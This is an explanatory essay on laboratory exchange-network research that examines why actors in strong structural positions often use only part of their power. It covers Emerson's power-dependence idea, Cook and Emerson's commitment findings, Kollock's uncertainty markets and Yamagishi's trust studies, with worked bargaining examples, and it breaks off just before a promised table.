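# Why actors with structural power in exchange networks often do not fully exploit it

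## Exchange networks, structural power and how its use is measured

An exchange network is a set of three or more actors, people or organizations, linked by relations in which they can trade things they value. A wholesaler who needs one cartload of apples and can buy it from either of two farmers, neither of whom has another customer, will get a good price regardless of the wholesaler's skill or character. Sociologists call this advantage structural power, meaning the capacity to obtain favorable terms that comes from an actor's position, above all from having alternatives that its partners lack. Since the 1970s they have built small exchange networks in the laboratory, assigned volunteers to the positions and recorded what each earns. Volunteers in strong positions usually earn more than their partners, but often a good deal less than the position would allow. Researchers have attributed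 this to inexperience, caution, fairness and attachment. Knowing which explanation is right would help predict what a payoff-maximizing agent would do in the same position, meaning an agent, human or artificial, that values only its own total payoff and gives no weight to fairness, feeling or the relation itself.

### Power as dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave this research its idea of power. He objected to ranking people as more or less powerful in general, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. Power, for him, belongs to a relation and rests on dependence. An actor's dependence on another grows with how much it wants what the other controls, and shrinks with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. A home builder depends heavily on a lender if the builder badly wants the house and nobody else will lend the money.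 X's power over Y is then the same quantity as Y's dependence on X:

power of X over Y = dependence of Y on X

X and Y each have power over the other to the extent that the other depends on them. X's power advantage is the difference between X's power over Y and Y's power over X. In *Exchange and Power*, a reference article on the field, Hasenour and Harrell still locate power in patterns of dependence and in positions within a network.

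Emerson defined X's power over Y as a potential, the amount of resistance by Y that X could overcome. It may not show in a particular dealing, because X may demand nothing, or only what Y is happy to give. Structural power therefore differs from power use, which is the degree to which an actor turns structural power into unequal benefits. Experimenters measure power use by how the two sides divide the profits. If structural power and power use were treated as the same thing, an actor who settled for half would count as having no power, and there would be no unused power to explain.

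Emerson also thought that unbalanced relations were unstable. The weaker side can lose interest in the goods, find other suppliers, give the stronger side status that it comes to value, or combine with others so that the stronger side has no alternative partners. Laboratory networks rule out most of these responses. *Social Exchange Networks*, a review by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, describes a 1984 experiment in which Cook and Gillmore let two weak actors form a coalition against a strong one. The weak actors did so more readily when the imbalance was greater, and the coalition and the strong actor then shared the profits almost equally. Most of the networks discussed below do not allow coalitions, so something else must keep the strong actor from taking more.

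An alternative partner gives an actor power only if the network is negatively connected, meaning that trading with one partner reduces or rules out trade with another in the same round. The wholesaler who needs a single cartload is in such a network, because buying from one farmer means not buying from the other. In a positively connected network, as Neuhofer and colleagues use the term, a trade in one relation leaves the others open, as when the wholesaler has room for both cartloads. Most of the experiments concern negatively connected networks, which are harsh because actors can be excluded, or left without a trading partner in a round.

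### The standard laboratory setting

In 1983, the sociologists Karen Cook and Richard Emerson, with Gillmore and Yamagishi, published the design that most later experiments copied. The experimenter randomly assigns each subject to a position in a small network. Linked subjects bargain over a fixed number of points, sending offers and counter-offers until they agree or time runs out. A pair that fails to agree gains nothing. This is negotiated exchange, in which both sides agree on terms, usually binding, before anything changes hands.

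Skvoretz (2016) describes in *The South Carolina Network Exchange Datasets* how one laboratory ran such sessions between 1989 and 1998. The subjects were undergraduates who did not know one another. They sat at terminals in separate rooms and practised against a simple computer program, then bargained in rounds of three to five minutes, typically over 24 points. Points were worth money, and subjects were told to earn as many as possible. Subjects usually moved to a new position between periods, which the 1983 design did not allow. This rotation probably makes inequality easier to accept, since a person who gets 1 point in one period may be in a position to get 23 in a later one.

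In one recorded negotiation from February 1994, among four people connected in a line, a subject at one end opened by asking for 15 of the 24 points. The neighbor, who was new to the experiment but had a second possible partner, demanded 22 two seconds later and raised the demand to 23 four seconds after that. The subject at the end came down to 14. The neighbor evidently had no inhibition about asking for nearly all the points, although these demands were not yet an agreement.

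Experiments differ in how much subjects know. In a restricted-information setting, subjects may not know what others earn, the shape of the network or their own position in it. The 1983 experiment restricted information to keep preferences for equity out of the bargaining. Equity here means that each party's outcome is proportional to its contribution, so equal contributions call for an equal split. Subjects who cannot see the other side's profit cannot tell whether a split is equal. Many later experiments use full information, in which subjects know the sum to be divided, the shape of the network and their own position. Advantaged subjects can then see both their advantage and how little their partners are getting. A difference in power use between the two settings would not by itself show which piece of knowledge caused it.

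Dividing a pool of points is also an unusual kind of trade. A chapter of *The Effects of Externalities on Partner Choice and Payoffs* reports an experiment in which some pairs divided a pool while others traded goods that they valued differently. The pairs with a pool almost always settled near the equal split of 36 each, with a variance in payoffs of 4. In the most realistic trading condition, the variance was 219, and in more than 60 percent of agreements the pair missed a deal that would have made one of them better off without making the other worse off. When the pool is visible, the equal split is obvious and subjects don't have to search for a good deal. The experiment used isolated pairs, so it doesn't show how much the results on networks would change if subjects traded goods.

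### A worked example: the line A–B–C

In a network of three people arranged in a line, A–B–C, A and C can each trade only with B. Each trade is worth 24 points, and each person may trade once per round. B can therefore always find a partner, but either A or C must go without one.

Suppose B and A begin with an even split. C earns nothing, so in the next round C offers B 13 points and keeps 11. B accepts, and A earns nothing that round. If the person left out always offers B one point more than B got last time, the rounds go as follows.

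| Round | B trades with | B's share | Partner's share | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12 | 12 | C |
| 2 | C | 13 | 11 | A |
| 3 | A | 14 | 10 | C |
| 4 | C | 15 | 9 | A |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 11 | A | 22 | 2 | C |
| 12 | C | 23 | 1 | A |

The bidding stops after round 12, because the only better offer would be all 24 points, and A would gain nothing by making it. B has only taken the better of two offers each round. B did not need to ask for more, or even know that A and C were competing. Cook and Emerson reported in 1978 that positions can give power to people who don't know they have it. Bonacich's (2011) *Exchange Networks*, a computer simulation with the same 24 points and one trade per round, uses a slightly more complex rule. Simulated actors offer more after a round in which they were left out, and less after a round in which they traded.

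Other arguments lead to nearly the same figure. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare model the case as one seller linked to two buyers and show that the only stable outcome gives the seller everything. If the buyer who trades were keeping 5 points, the excluded buyer could offer the seller a little more, and both the seller and that buyer would gain from the new deal. The same is true of any amount above zero. Sociologists usually put the limit at 23, which leaves the partner one point as a reason to agree. Accordingly, Borch and Girard, in *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks*, give about 23 of 24 as the expected result for this line and class it as a strong-power network, one whose structure lets the favored position take nearly everything.

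A third derivation comes from network exchange theory, a rival to Emerson's account. Lewis and Willer (2017), in *Does Social Value Orientation Theory Apply to Social Relations?*, set out its central equation. Each bargainer weighs its best hope against what it would be left with if the talks failed, and its resistance to an offer of P points is

R = (best hope − P) / (P − fallback)

The two sides should agree where their resistances are equal. For two people with no alternatives, each with a best hope of 23 and a fallback of 0, that gives 12 each. Now suppose B holds an offer of 12 from C while bargaining with A. B's fallback is then 12 and A's is still 0, so B's predicted share is 15.9. If each deal becomes the offer A has to beat in the next round, B's predicted share rises to 17.8, then 18.9, and approaches 23 in smaller and smaller steps.

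The theories disagree about weak-power networks, where exclusion is possible but not inevitable. In a line of four, everyone can trade if each end pairs with its neighbor, and the ends are left without a partner only when the two people in the middle trade with each other. Neuhofer and colleagues report a comparison of ten theories in which a model built on resistance predicted best and a formal version of Emerson's approach came ninth. For A–B–C, the choice of theory hardly matters, since all the arguments above give 23 or 24.

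### An index of power use

With the even split at one end and 23 at the other, a simple index of power use in the line A–B–C is

(B's share − 12) / 11

The index is 0 when B takes half of the 24 points and 1 when B takes 23. If people in position B average 17 points per trade, the index is 5/11, or about 45 percent, so on average they use a little under half of their advantage.

An average taken while the bidding is still going on will look like restraint. In the table above, B's average over the twelve rounds is 17.5, which gives an index of 50 percent, even though B turned down nothing and the final split was as unequal as possible. Experimenters therefore often discard the early rounds. Borch and Girard, for example, averaged only the last ten.

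The index also measures a single trade, not a whole session. If every trade in the line is an even split and A and C take turns trading with B, B earns 12 points per round while A and C average 6 each. A person in position B who insists on equal trades therefore still earns twice as much as either partner over the session. Subjects judging fairness may compare earnings from each trade or from the whole session.

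The ceiling has to fit the network. Borch and Girard found that people in the middle of a four-person line took 14.1 points in the first trade of a round. The formula for A–B–C, which uses a ceiling of 23 points, converts this to 19 percent. But nobody expects people in the middle of a four-person line to get 23 points, so the low percentage is weak evidence of restraint.

Their data on a five-person line come closer to the example. When the two people at one end trade early in a round, the other three are left in a line with one person in the middle. The people in that middle position earned 18.8 points on average, or 62 percent on the index, about four points less than the expected 23. This average comes from twelve observations that varied widely. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because the line of three existed only for the rest of the round, which left the two outer people little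 time to bid against each other.

### How people respond to being included or left out

The bidding account assumes that people who are left out concede and people who trade ask for more next time. Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky (1997), in *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*, noted that every network exchange theory of power seemed to make this assumption, and tested it in an experiment. The tendency to concede after exclusion was significantly stronger than the tendency to raise demands after a trade. After trading with one of several possible partners, people clearly asked for more from that partner, but not from the ones they had left out.

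The same reasoning applies to the line when B has traded with A for 12 points and C has nothing. In the next round B asks more of A, who has just had a good round, but no more than before of C, who is under pressure. B's share still rises, but only as fast as C makes concessions. A payoff-maximizing agent in B's position would press C as well, and probably harder than A, so B leaves some of its advantage unused. A habit of asking for slightly more where the last deal worked would be enough to explain this, without a norm of fairness. However, sympathy for the partner who got nothing would produce the same pattern, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the pattern alone.

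The difference in strength between the two responses also matters for A and C, because they take turns being left out. Suppose that each of them concedes one point after a round without a trade and takes one point back after a round with one, while B accepts the best offer. The two adjustments cancel, and B's share moves back and forth between 12 and 13 forever. If they concede two points and take back one, B's share climbs, but it first reaches 23 in round 20 rather than round 12. B's advantage can thus grow without any effort by B only because people respond more strongly to exclusion than to success, and even then a session may well end before the advantage reaches its limit.

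Skvoretz and Zhang (1997), in *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks*, examined the same assumption with data from five networks. People generally responded in the assumed direction, but again their responses to inclusion and exclusion were not symmetric. The size of the responses depended on the subjects' experience, their position, and whether the network was strong-power or weak-power. The effect of experience makes it harder to infer restraint from an average, because the same network can produce different shares at the same point in a session depending on how much practice the subjects have had.

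### Three reasons for a shortfall

So a person in position B may end up with 17 points for quite different reasons, and the index is 45 percent in every case.

B may not see the advantage. When information is restricted, the screen may not reveal it, and even a subject who sees the full network chart may not work out what it implies. In that case, B would take more if somebody explained the position, or after watching A and C improve their offers over enough rounds.

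B may hold back because it calculates that demanding more is too risky. With a few seconds left in the round and 17 points on offer, demanding 20 has a higher expected payoff only if the chance of getting it is better than 85 percent, because failure means zero. B may also want to keep a reliable partner for later rounds, or fear that A and C will combine or retaliate. In these cases B is still maximizing its payoff, and would take more as soon as the risk disappeared.

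B may also hold back out of preference. B may think an even split is right, dislike being so far ahead (economists call this inequity aversion), or have come to like A. This case is distinct because B would settle for less even when certain that A would accept 1 point and that nothing bad would follow.

An experiment by Lewis and Willer directly tests the role of preference. They used a questionnaire to sort students into "prosocials", who prefer outcomes that are large in total and equal, and "proselfs", who care about their own payoff or about being ahead. They put one type at the center of a strong-power network with three outer positions, two of which had to go without a trade in every round. Everyone could see the whole network and all offers. The pool was 37 points, an odd number chosen to make an exact half less obvious. Lewis and Willer told subjects to negotiate "as you see fit",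 whereas subjects in earlier experiments in this tradition had been told to earn as much as possible. If preference governed the outcome, prosocials at the center should have imposed equality and averaged 18.5 points, but they averaged 25.0. Proselfs averaged 27.7, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

Lewis and Willer conclude that the two types are indistinguishable in exchange, which is a little stronger than their data warrant. With 20 prosocial and 14 proself centers, and a standard deviation of about 5 points in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points. In a four-person line, the prosocials in the middle again earned slightly less, 18.9 points against 19.7, and the difference was again not significant. The experiment does rule out the possibility that prosocial people with structural power simply decline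 to use it.

With the index adapted to a pool of 37 points, where an even split is 18.5 and the ceiling is 36, prosocials used 37 percent of their advantage and proselfs 53 percent. The proselfs were selected for caring about their own payoff and could see the whole network, yet they left nearly half of their advantage unused. A taste for equality, at least as the questionnaire measures it, cannot be the main reason. They may not have understood the network they saw, they may have preferred a safe deal to a long haggle, or the sessions, which lasted 10 to 20 rounds, may have ended before the outer positions had finished bidding against each other.

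## Cook and Emerson's 1978 experiment on equity and commitment

People who care mainly about their own payoff, like Lewis and Willer's proselfs, must have some reason other than a taste for equality when they leave an advantage unused. One possible reason is behavioral commitment, which means trading repeatedly with the same partner when alternatives, including better ones, are available. In *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks*, Cook and Emerson (1978) reported that positions gave people power even when they did not know what position they held, and that concern for equity and commitments between partners both limited the use of that power. Where power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments than men. Unlike concern for equity, which can restrain only people who know what others earn, commitment can restrain anyone who stops looking for a better offer, regardless of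 what they know or think is fair.

### How the experiment varied power

In the line A–B–C, B is strong because A and C have no other partner. In the 1978 networks, however, everyone had the same number of possible partners, and only the value of the relations varied, according to Neuhofer and colleagues. All relations were equally valuable in the balanced network, while in the unbalanced network a trade with the person at the center was worth more than a trade between two people on the periphery.

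An example with invented numbers shows how this creates power. Four people can each trade with any of the other three, once per round, and every trade is worth 24 points. Two trades take place in each round, so everyone trades, and the only stable outcome is 12 points each. In a second version, a trade between two peripheral people is worth only 8 points, while a trade with the center is still worth 24. When the center trades with one of the three, the other two have only each other, and an even split gives them 4 points apiece. If the center's partner is keeping 12, either of the others would do better by offering the center 13 and keeping 11. The bidding continues until a trade with the center leaves a peripheral person with about 4 points, no more than a trade on the periphery would bring. The center then gets about 20, even though its partners can always trade with somebody else, because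 those other trades are worth much less.

As this logic predicts, the profits of the center and the periphery converged in balanced networks until little difference remained, while the difference persisted in unbalanced networks. The convergence in balanced networks shows that the bargaining procedure does not by itself favor the center.

Apart from Cook and Gillmore's work on coalitions, researchers did little further research on value as a source of power until the late 1990s. In *The value of exchange*, Molm later found that the value of an actor's alternatives affects power use about as strongly as their availability does. The effect appeared both in negotiated exchange and in reciprocal exchange, where each side gives separately without bargaining. To judge its own power, an actor therefore has to know what its partners' other trades are worth, which is harder to find out than how many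 partners they have.

People at the center of the 1978 networks did not know that their partners were doing badly, so they could not have been holding back out of fairness to them. Their profits still showed the advantage of their position. If the center's profits stay below the limit under such conditions, the cause must be something else, such as slow bidding or commitment.

### What happened when people learned of the inequality

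Cook and Emerson then told the members of the network how unequal their profits were. In the trades that followed, the more powerful members demanded less and the weaker members demanded more. The participants did not think the power difference justified the inequality it had produced.

Practice alone is unlikely to explain why the center asked for less after the disclosure. Without the disclosure, continued bidding should have raised the center's profits, or at least kept them steady.

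It is less clear whose sense of fairness led the center to take less, because both sides learned of the inequality. If all the peripheral people start asking for more, the center's best available offer gets worse, and even a center that cares only about its own payoff will settle for less. Cook and Hegtvedt's later finding that disadvantaged people judge unequal profits more harshly than advantaged people do would fit this account. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling only the center about the inequality. A payoff-maximizing center would learn that its partners have been accepting very little and would, if anything, ask for more. If the center asked for less even though its partners' offers had not changed, its own sense of fairness would be the natural explanation.

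The disclosure itself may also have influenced people, because experimenters who interrupt a bargaining session to point out an inequality may seem to disapprove of it. The experiment is good evidence that visible inequality reduces power use, but weaker evidence that the powerful gave up anything they could have kept.

### How Cook and Emerson measured commitment

Cook and Emerson thought of commitment as an attachment between people that leads them to keep trading with each other. They measured it through behavior, as how often a person traded with a given partner relative to all opportunities to trade. Someone with three possible partners who trades with one of them in 15 of 20 rounds has a rate of 75 percent, while choosing partners at random would give about 33 percent. They found that power use was lower where commitment was higher.

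A high rate of repeated trade does not always indicate attachment, because some networks steer people toward the same partner. In a kite-shaped network of four people, the person at the center has three possible partners, two people have two, and the last has only one. The person with one option can trade only with the center, so everyone can trade if those two pair up and the other two do the same. Skvoretz and Willer observed in 1993 that this network promotes these pairings. People in it may therefore trade with the same partner round after round without feeling any attachment. In the line A–B–C, the structure gives B no reason to favor A over C, so repeated trade with A needs another explanation.

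### Why staying with one partner lowers power use

B has an advantage in the line because A fears losing the trade to C. In the earlier bidding example, B gained each extra point only because B had just left somebody out.

Now suppose that B likes dealing with A and goes to C only in every fourth round. The bidding rule stays the same.

| Rounds | B trades with | B's share | Better offer that B refuses |
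|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | 12 | 13 from C, in rounds 2 and 3 |
| 4 | C | 13 | none |
| 5–7 | A | 14 | 15 from C, in rounds 6 and 7 |
| 8 | C | 15 | none |
| 9–11 | A | 16 | 17 from C, in rounds 10 and 11 |
| 12 | C | 17 | none |

B averages 14.25 points instead of 17.5, and the index of power use falls from 50 percent to about 20 percent. If the session continued, B would reach 23 points in round 24, twice as late as before.

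B's loss from staying committed to A is easy to underestimate. B earns 171 points over the twelve rounds, compared with 210 for a B who always took the best offer. Only 6 of the 39 points lost come from better offers that B refused, one point for each of six refusals. The other 33 would have come from offers that A and C never made, because B's loyalty to A had slowed the bidding. If B never trades with C, the refused offers account for only 11 of the 66 points lost. A person can therefore give up a large part of a structural advantage while believing that they lose almost nothing by being loyal.

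Commitment can even make B's share shrink instead of grow. Suppose again that A and C each concede two points after a round without a trade and take one back after a round with one, in line with the asymmetry that Thye and colleagues found. A's offers then improve only if A goes without a trade in more than a third of the rounds. If B trades with A in three rounds out of four, A takes back three points for every two it concedes, and B's share from A slowly shrinks. C, who is usually left without a trade, raises its offers quickly. By round 7, B is accepting 9 points from A while C is offering 21. Few people would stay loyal to A for 12 points less, so a lasting commitment probably requires either a strong reason to stay or a C who has given up bidding.

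Trading with the same partner does not lower power use by itself. Suppose B tells A about each of C's bids and A matches them. B then trades with A in every round, so B's rate of commitment is 100 percent, yet B's share climbs to 23 just as it would if B kept switching. A makes these concessions because B could credibly leave. Power use falls when B stops comparing offers, or when A realizes B will not act on the comparison. Measuring commitment by frequency of trade groups a loyal B with a B who uses C's bids as a threat, which probably makes the effect of loyalty look smaller than it is.

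Outside the laboratory, B may also lose the alternative. In most experiments, C has to stay in the network, so B can start the bidding again at any time if B tires of A. But a wholesaler who buys from the same farmer every year may find that the other farmer has stopped growing apples. Eric Rice argued in a 2002 dissertation that advantaged actors who commit to a disadvantaged partner neglect the alternatives on which their power rests, and that inequality declines as those relations weaken.

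### Did commitment cause the restraint?

The association that Cook and Emerson found has several possible explanations. A weak actor who can choose between trades will return to a strong partner who demands less, so moderate demands can attract commitment. Some people may also dislike haggling, which would tend to make them both accept even splits and return to a partner they know.

Network structure can produce the same association. In *Commitment in exchange relations* (1996), Lawler and Yoon predicted that more equal power leads to more frequent trade, then to good feeling, and then to commitment. Their later experiment, *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations* (1998), found that cohesion developed through emotion in relations of equal power but not in relations of unequal power. If so, this kind of attachment is most common where neither partner has much of a power advantage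 to exploit. The same experiment found that central actors exploited peripheral ones less when everyone shared a group identity. The shared identity did not affect cohesion within pairs, so restraint can arise without a special bond between two partners.

Randomly assigning commitment would settle much of this. An experimenter could require some people in position B to trade with A for ten rounds, leave others free to switch, and let both groups bargain over the price. Rice's experiment came closer to this design than a plain correlation does. He varied whether people could go back on their agreements, which encouraged commitment in one of his two networks, and he argued that commitment then made profits more equal. But a strong actor whose partner can break a promise also has a direct reason to offer better terms, so the greater equality may not have come from commitment.

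Commitment almost certainly lowers power use to some extent, since A has little reason to improve an offer if B never leaves. But it is unclear how much of the association in the 1978 data this effect explains, because the same data would appear if commitment had a small effect and fair actors were much better at keeping their partners.

### Strong and weak actors have different reasons to commit

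How often two people trade does not show which of them chose to stay. In the unbalanced four-person network described above, the center gives something up by ignoring two of the three people competing to trade with it. A peripheral person who always trades with the center usually gives up much less.

Commitment restrains power only when the strong side is reluctant to leave. If only the weak side is loyal, it can end up worse off. A peripheral person who refuses to trade with anyone except the center gives up the fallback of earning 4 points from a peripheral trade. If the person at the center notices, they can offer 1 point instead of 4.

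Two peripheral people could also commit to each other. They would share 8 points in every round, leaving each with about as much as they would get by competing. The center would then have only one willing partner, who could hold out for 12. The commitment would thus shift 8 points from the center to the third peripheral person, who did nothing to earn them. Either member of the pair could do better by offering the center more than 12, so without an agreement or a strong bond, the pair will probably not last.

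A weak actor can try to win the strong actor's commitment. Suppose A in the line offers B 18 of the 24 points in every round, on condition that B stops dealing with C. Over twelve rounds B would earn 216 points, slightly more than the 210 from unrestrained bidding, and A would earn 72 instead of 42. C would lose the 36 points it earned in the original example. A and B both gain because A gives B a large share from the start instead of letting the bidding raise it slowly. B earns more under this arrangement in sessions of up to 13 rounds. In longer sessions, the 23 points a round available from competition more than make up for the lower earnings at the start.

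C can immediately counter A with an offer of 19, and a payoff-maximizing B that has made no binding promise will take it. The bidding then resumes from a higher level. A therefore needs B to value something that C cannot outbid. Emerson had suggested that status could serve this purpose. A 1972 conference paper by Leik and Leik treated interpersonal commitment as a mechanism that balances unequal relations. Where partners can cheat, a reputation for keeping one's word could also serve this purpose.

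How much people give up by staying loyal to a partner also depends on the network. Rice found that letting people break agreements encouraged commitment in a network where everyone could find a partner, but not in a T-shaped network where two people were left out of every round. When two excluded people are competing to get back in, leaving a partner is very tempting. Lewis and Willer's network also left two people out of every round, so commitment is a doubtful explanation for the restraint of their proselfs. It is more plausible in networks where powerful actors have a smaller advantage and so give up less by staying loyal.

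### Women and men

In networks with unequal power, women in the 1978 experiment formed stronger commitments to their partners than men did. Commitment went together with lower power use, but these results do not by themselves show that women exploited strong positions less. The additional commitment may have been mostly among women in weak positions, who stayed with one another or with the center.

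The finding concerns networks with unequal power. A general preference for familiar partners should make women more committed in balanced networks too. If the difference appeared only where power was unequal, it is more likely that women and men responded differently to inequality or to the risk of a bad deal. Some of the women may also have behaved like the men until they noticed that the same people kept losing.

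Later research helps only indirectly. In *Gender, Power, and Legitimation*, Molm (1986) studied the use of power, which is related to commitment but is not the same thing. She noted that there were many theories about sex differences in the use of power, but few studies had observed how men and women use it when the structure is unequal. She tested the predictions of three of these theories, one of which attributes the differences to socialization.

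Other evidence suggests that position explains part of what people attribute to gender. In network data from 40 groups, women stressed the equality of their relationships more than men did, but much of this difference came from the positions they occupied. Galinsky, Turek and colleagues, in *Are Many Sex/Gender Differences Really Power Differences?*, compared known differences between men and women with the effects of giving people more or less power in experiments. They found that 71 percent of the sex differences matched the effects of power and 8 percent were in the opposite direction. Such a match does not establish the cause, and traits such as assertiveness and self-evaluation differ from loyalty to a trading partner. Still, people who have had less power outside the laboratory may have learned to hold on to a reliable partner, and they could keep doing so in a position where they no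 longer need to. The 1978 difference comes from one experiment, and these later studies neither confirm nor overturn it, so it would be unwise to base a general claim about women and men on it.

### Commitment and the difference between social and economic exchange

Cook and Emerson ended their article by discussing how commitment distinguishes social from economic exchange theory. In the simplest economic account of a market, partners are interchangeable, and a buyer takes the best price regardless of who offers it or who supplied the goods last week. The uncommitted B in the line behaves this way. But if B's history with A changes how B responds to an offer from C, a theory has to deal with the relation as a whole, because one that treats each trade separately will predict the wrong price.

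Their later work makes the contrast less sharp. In 1984 Cook and Emerson reported that people committed more when they were uncertain of reaching a satisfactory deal with anyone because, they argued, commitment increases the number of completed trades and therefore total benefits. Suppose that B can get 15 points from A in every round, or can look for a better deal and end up with nothing in one round out of five. Searching earns B more only if B averages more than 18.75 points in the rounds where it succeeds. If B stays with A because searching is unlikely to earn more, B is maximizing its payoff, which an economist could easily explain.

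Economic theory can also explain loyalty that depends on expectations about the future. In 1996, James Montgomery modeled social exchange as a repeated game, in which each side's conduct now affects how the other treats it later. His model plausibly explained the stable, reciprocal advice-giving among colleagues that the sociologist Peter Blau had observed in a work group but could not explain with his own theory of exchange.

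Repeated trade alone therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of theory. Evidence that could distinguish them would be a B who stays with A in the last round of a session, with time left to deal, although C's offer is higher and just as certain, because no payoff-maximizing agent would do that. A commitment rate calculated over a whole session can be the same for this B and for one who stayed only while it was profitable.

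## Trading with partners who may cheat: Kollock's markets and the United States–Japan experiment

Most of the experiments covered so far used the strictly binding agreements that Neuhofer and colleagues describe, so a partner who promised B 15 points delivered them. A wholesaler has no such guarantee and may find rotten apples under the good ones. Gautschi (2002), in *Trust and Exchange*, separates the problem of dividing a surplus from that of getting it produced at all, which arises when one side has to act first without an enforceable promise of a return. Binding agreements remove the second problem. Without them, B has a reason to keep trading with A regardless of fairness or affection, because A has delivered before and C may not.

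### Rice and rubber

A buyer can judge the quality of rice fairly easily before paying for it, but not the quality of rubber. Kollock (1994), in *The Emergence of Exchange Structures*, reproduced this difference in the laboratory with two simulated markets. According to *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty* (Cheshire and Cook, 2004), traders in the first market knew the true value of the goods while they bargained. In the second, Kollock withheld the true value until negotiations ended, which allowed traders to misrepresent what they were selling.

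Traders in the second market were more likely to commit to particular partners. They kept dealing with those who had described their goods honestly, and passed up untested partners who might have been more profitable. Traders in the two markets also differed significantly in how much they cared about their own and others' reputations and how much they trusted their partners.

Kollock's design can identify a cause of commitment, whereas the 1978 experiment showed only that commitment and moderate demands occurred together. Kollock decided who traded under uncertainty, so the difference in commitment between the markets was caused by uncertainty and not by some participants being more loyal to begin with. But he let trading patterns emerge freely instead of imposing a network with strong and weak positions. His experiment therefore explains why people commit, but not how commitment affects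 the profits of someone with structural power.

The result for trust arises because a seller of rubber who could have cheated but did not has given the buyer some evidence of honesty. Delivering good rice reveals little about a seller's character, since the buyer would have noticed bad rice. Bianchi (2020), in *Making Bonds of Solidarity from Economic Exchange*, also treats risk as the key to trust between partners, and observes that real markets have assurance structures that reduce this risk. Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000), in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, applied the same idea to people who give without any agreement.

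### When leaving a known partner pays

Suppose a known partner reliably pays 10 points per trade. A stranger from the market pays 16 if honest and nothing if not. If a proportion p of strangers are honest, a trade with a stranger is worth 16p on average, and leaving pays when

16p > 10, or p > 0.625

If three quarters of strangers are honest, the market pays 12 on average, and staying has an opportunity cost of 2 points per round.

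A risk-averse person needs better odds than that to leave. A common way to model risk aversion is to value each payoff at its square root, so that the first 10 points matter more than the next 10. The known partner is then worth √10, about 3.16, and the stranger is worth 4p, so leaving is better only when p exceeds 0.79. If three quarters of strangers are honest, this person stays and gives up a sixth of the average income available in the market, even with no attachment to the partner.

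These thresholds apply to a single trade, or to a series of trades with a new stranger each time. They change a lot if honesty is a lasting trait and a trader can keep an honest partner once found. Suppose two rounds are left, half of all strangers are always honest, the rest always cheat, and a trader who leaves the old partner cannot return. The first trade with a stranger is worth 8 on average. In the second round, the trader has an even chance of having found a partner who pays 16, and otherwise tries another stranger for an average of 8, so the second round is worth 12 on average. The total is 20, the same as staying with the known partner. For someone who cares only about average payoff, the threshold therefore drops from 0.625 to 0.5. With ten rounds left, it is about 0.19.

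A patient payoff-maximizing agent would therefore try strangers early and, once it found an honest one who pays 16, stay with that partner. This fits Kollock's traders reasonably well, since they returned to partners who had proved honest. The same reasoning does not justify staying for a whole session with the first partner who reliably pays 10, unless nearly all strangers are dishonest or the trader is very averse to risk. People who do stay never learn how honest the strangers were, so they have no chance to correct any undue pessimism they started with.

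### General trust, and the experiments in the United States and Japan

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his co-workers made this pessimism the center of a theory. Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, distinguish trust from assurance. Assurance is the belief that a partner will cooperate because cooperating is in the partner's interest, as when both sides expect to do business for years. Trust is a tendency to judge people favorably when information about them is incomplete, and general trust is the same tendency applied to strangers. Commitment provides assurance, which is useful when dealing with strangers is dangerous, but committed partners give up more as opportunities outside the relation improve. On their account, trust helps people leave a safe relation for those opportunities.

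The distinction bears on a disagreement about Japan. In *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*, Yamagishi writes that people generally believe trust is high in Japanese society, especially in business relations, while observers from Tocqueville to Fukuyama have credited Americans with a high level of general trust. Both views could be right if stable business relations in Japan rest mainly on assurance. A firm may rely completely on a supplier it has used for twenty years and still be wary of everyone else.

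In an early test, Yamagishi, Yamagishi and colleagues (1995), in *Trust and commitment formation*, simulated relations between buyers and sellers and found that social uncertainty, meaning the danger of exploitation by a partner, promoted commitment. They distinguished trust in a particular seller from general trust. Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues (1996), in *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty*, confirmed the effect of uncertainty and found that people with low general trust formed mutual commitments more often than people with high general trust. However, the predicted interaction between the two factors did not appear. This is a problem for the theory because distrustful people should have much more reason to stay with a known partner when cheating is a real danger than when it is not. If they commit more regardless of the danger, they may simply prefer familiar partners.

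In *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe (1998) reported two further experiments, conducted in those countries. Subjects could stay with their current partner or enter a pool of unknown ones. In every version of the design, the expected return was higher outside the current relation, but many subjects stayed anyway. Cheshire and Cook describe the opportunity costs these subjects accepted as sizeable.

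Uncertainty about either the likelihood or the size of a loss had this effect. Neither kind of uncertainty should matter to a person who knows the average payoff and cares only about that. But subjects who do not know how likely a loss is do not know the average either, and may underestimate what the pool would pay. Those who stayed may therefore have disliked the risk or mistakenly believed that they were choosing the better-paid option.

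General trust helps a little in deciding between these explanations. Low trusters again committed more often under uncertainty than high trusters, which suggests that beliefs about strangers matter. Cheshire and Cook add that low trusters commit quickest when uncertainty is high, while high trusters stay in the market longer. But they also describe high trusters as more willing to take risks, and a trust questionnaire may partly measure that willingness. An experimenter could separate beliefs from attitudes to risk by also asking subjects how many strangers they expect to be honest. A low truster who expects 80 percent to be honest but still commits to one partner is averse to risk.

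The American and Japanese experiments supported the predictions about uncertainty and general trust, so neither pattern seems peculiar to one culture. In a later study in the two countries, which Cheshire and Cook summarize, subjects decided how many coins to entrust to a partner, who could return them or not. Subjects entrusted more and cooperated more when they kept the same partner than when they met a new one each time. Letting people show trust by choosing the amount had only a small, short-lived effect among strangers. With random partners, Americans and Japanese cooperated at the same rate. A difference between the countries in everyday loyalty to business partners may therefore be due more to people's opportunities outside their relations than to how honestly they treat strangers.

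### How the fear of being cheated weakens a strong position

In the line A–B–C, B's power comes from being able to leave A for C. Suppose B knows A is reliable but has never dealt with C, who will deliver with probability p and otherwise leaves B with nothing. C can offer up to 23 of the 24 points, but that offer is worth only 23p to B on average, so A can keep B by offering slightly more than 23p. The table gives the highest share B can get from A by threatening to leave, and the index of power use, for a B who cares only about the average payoff and for one who is risk-averse in the same way as before.

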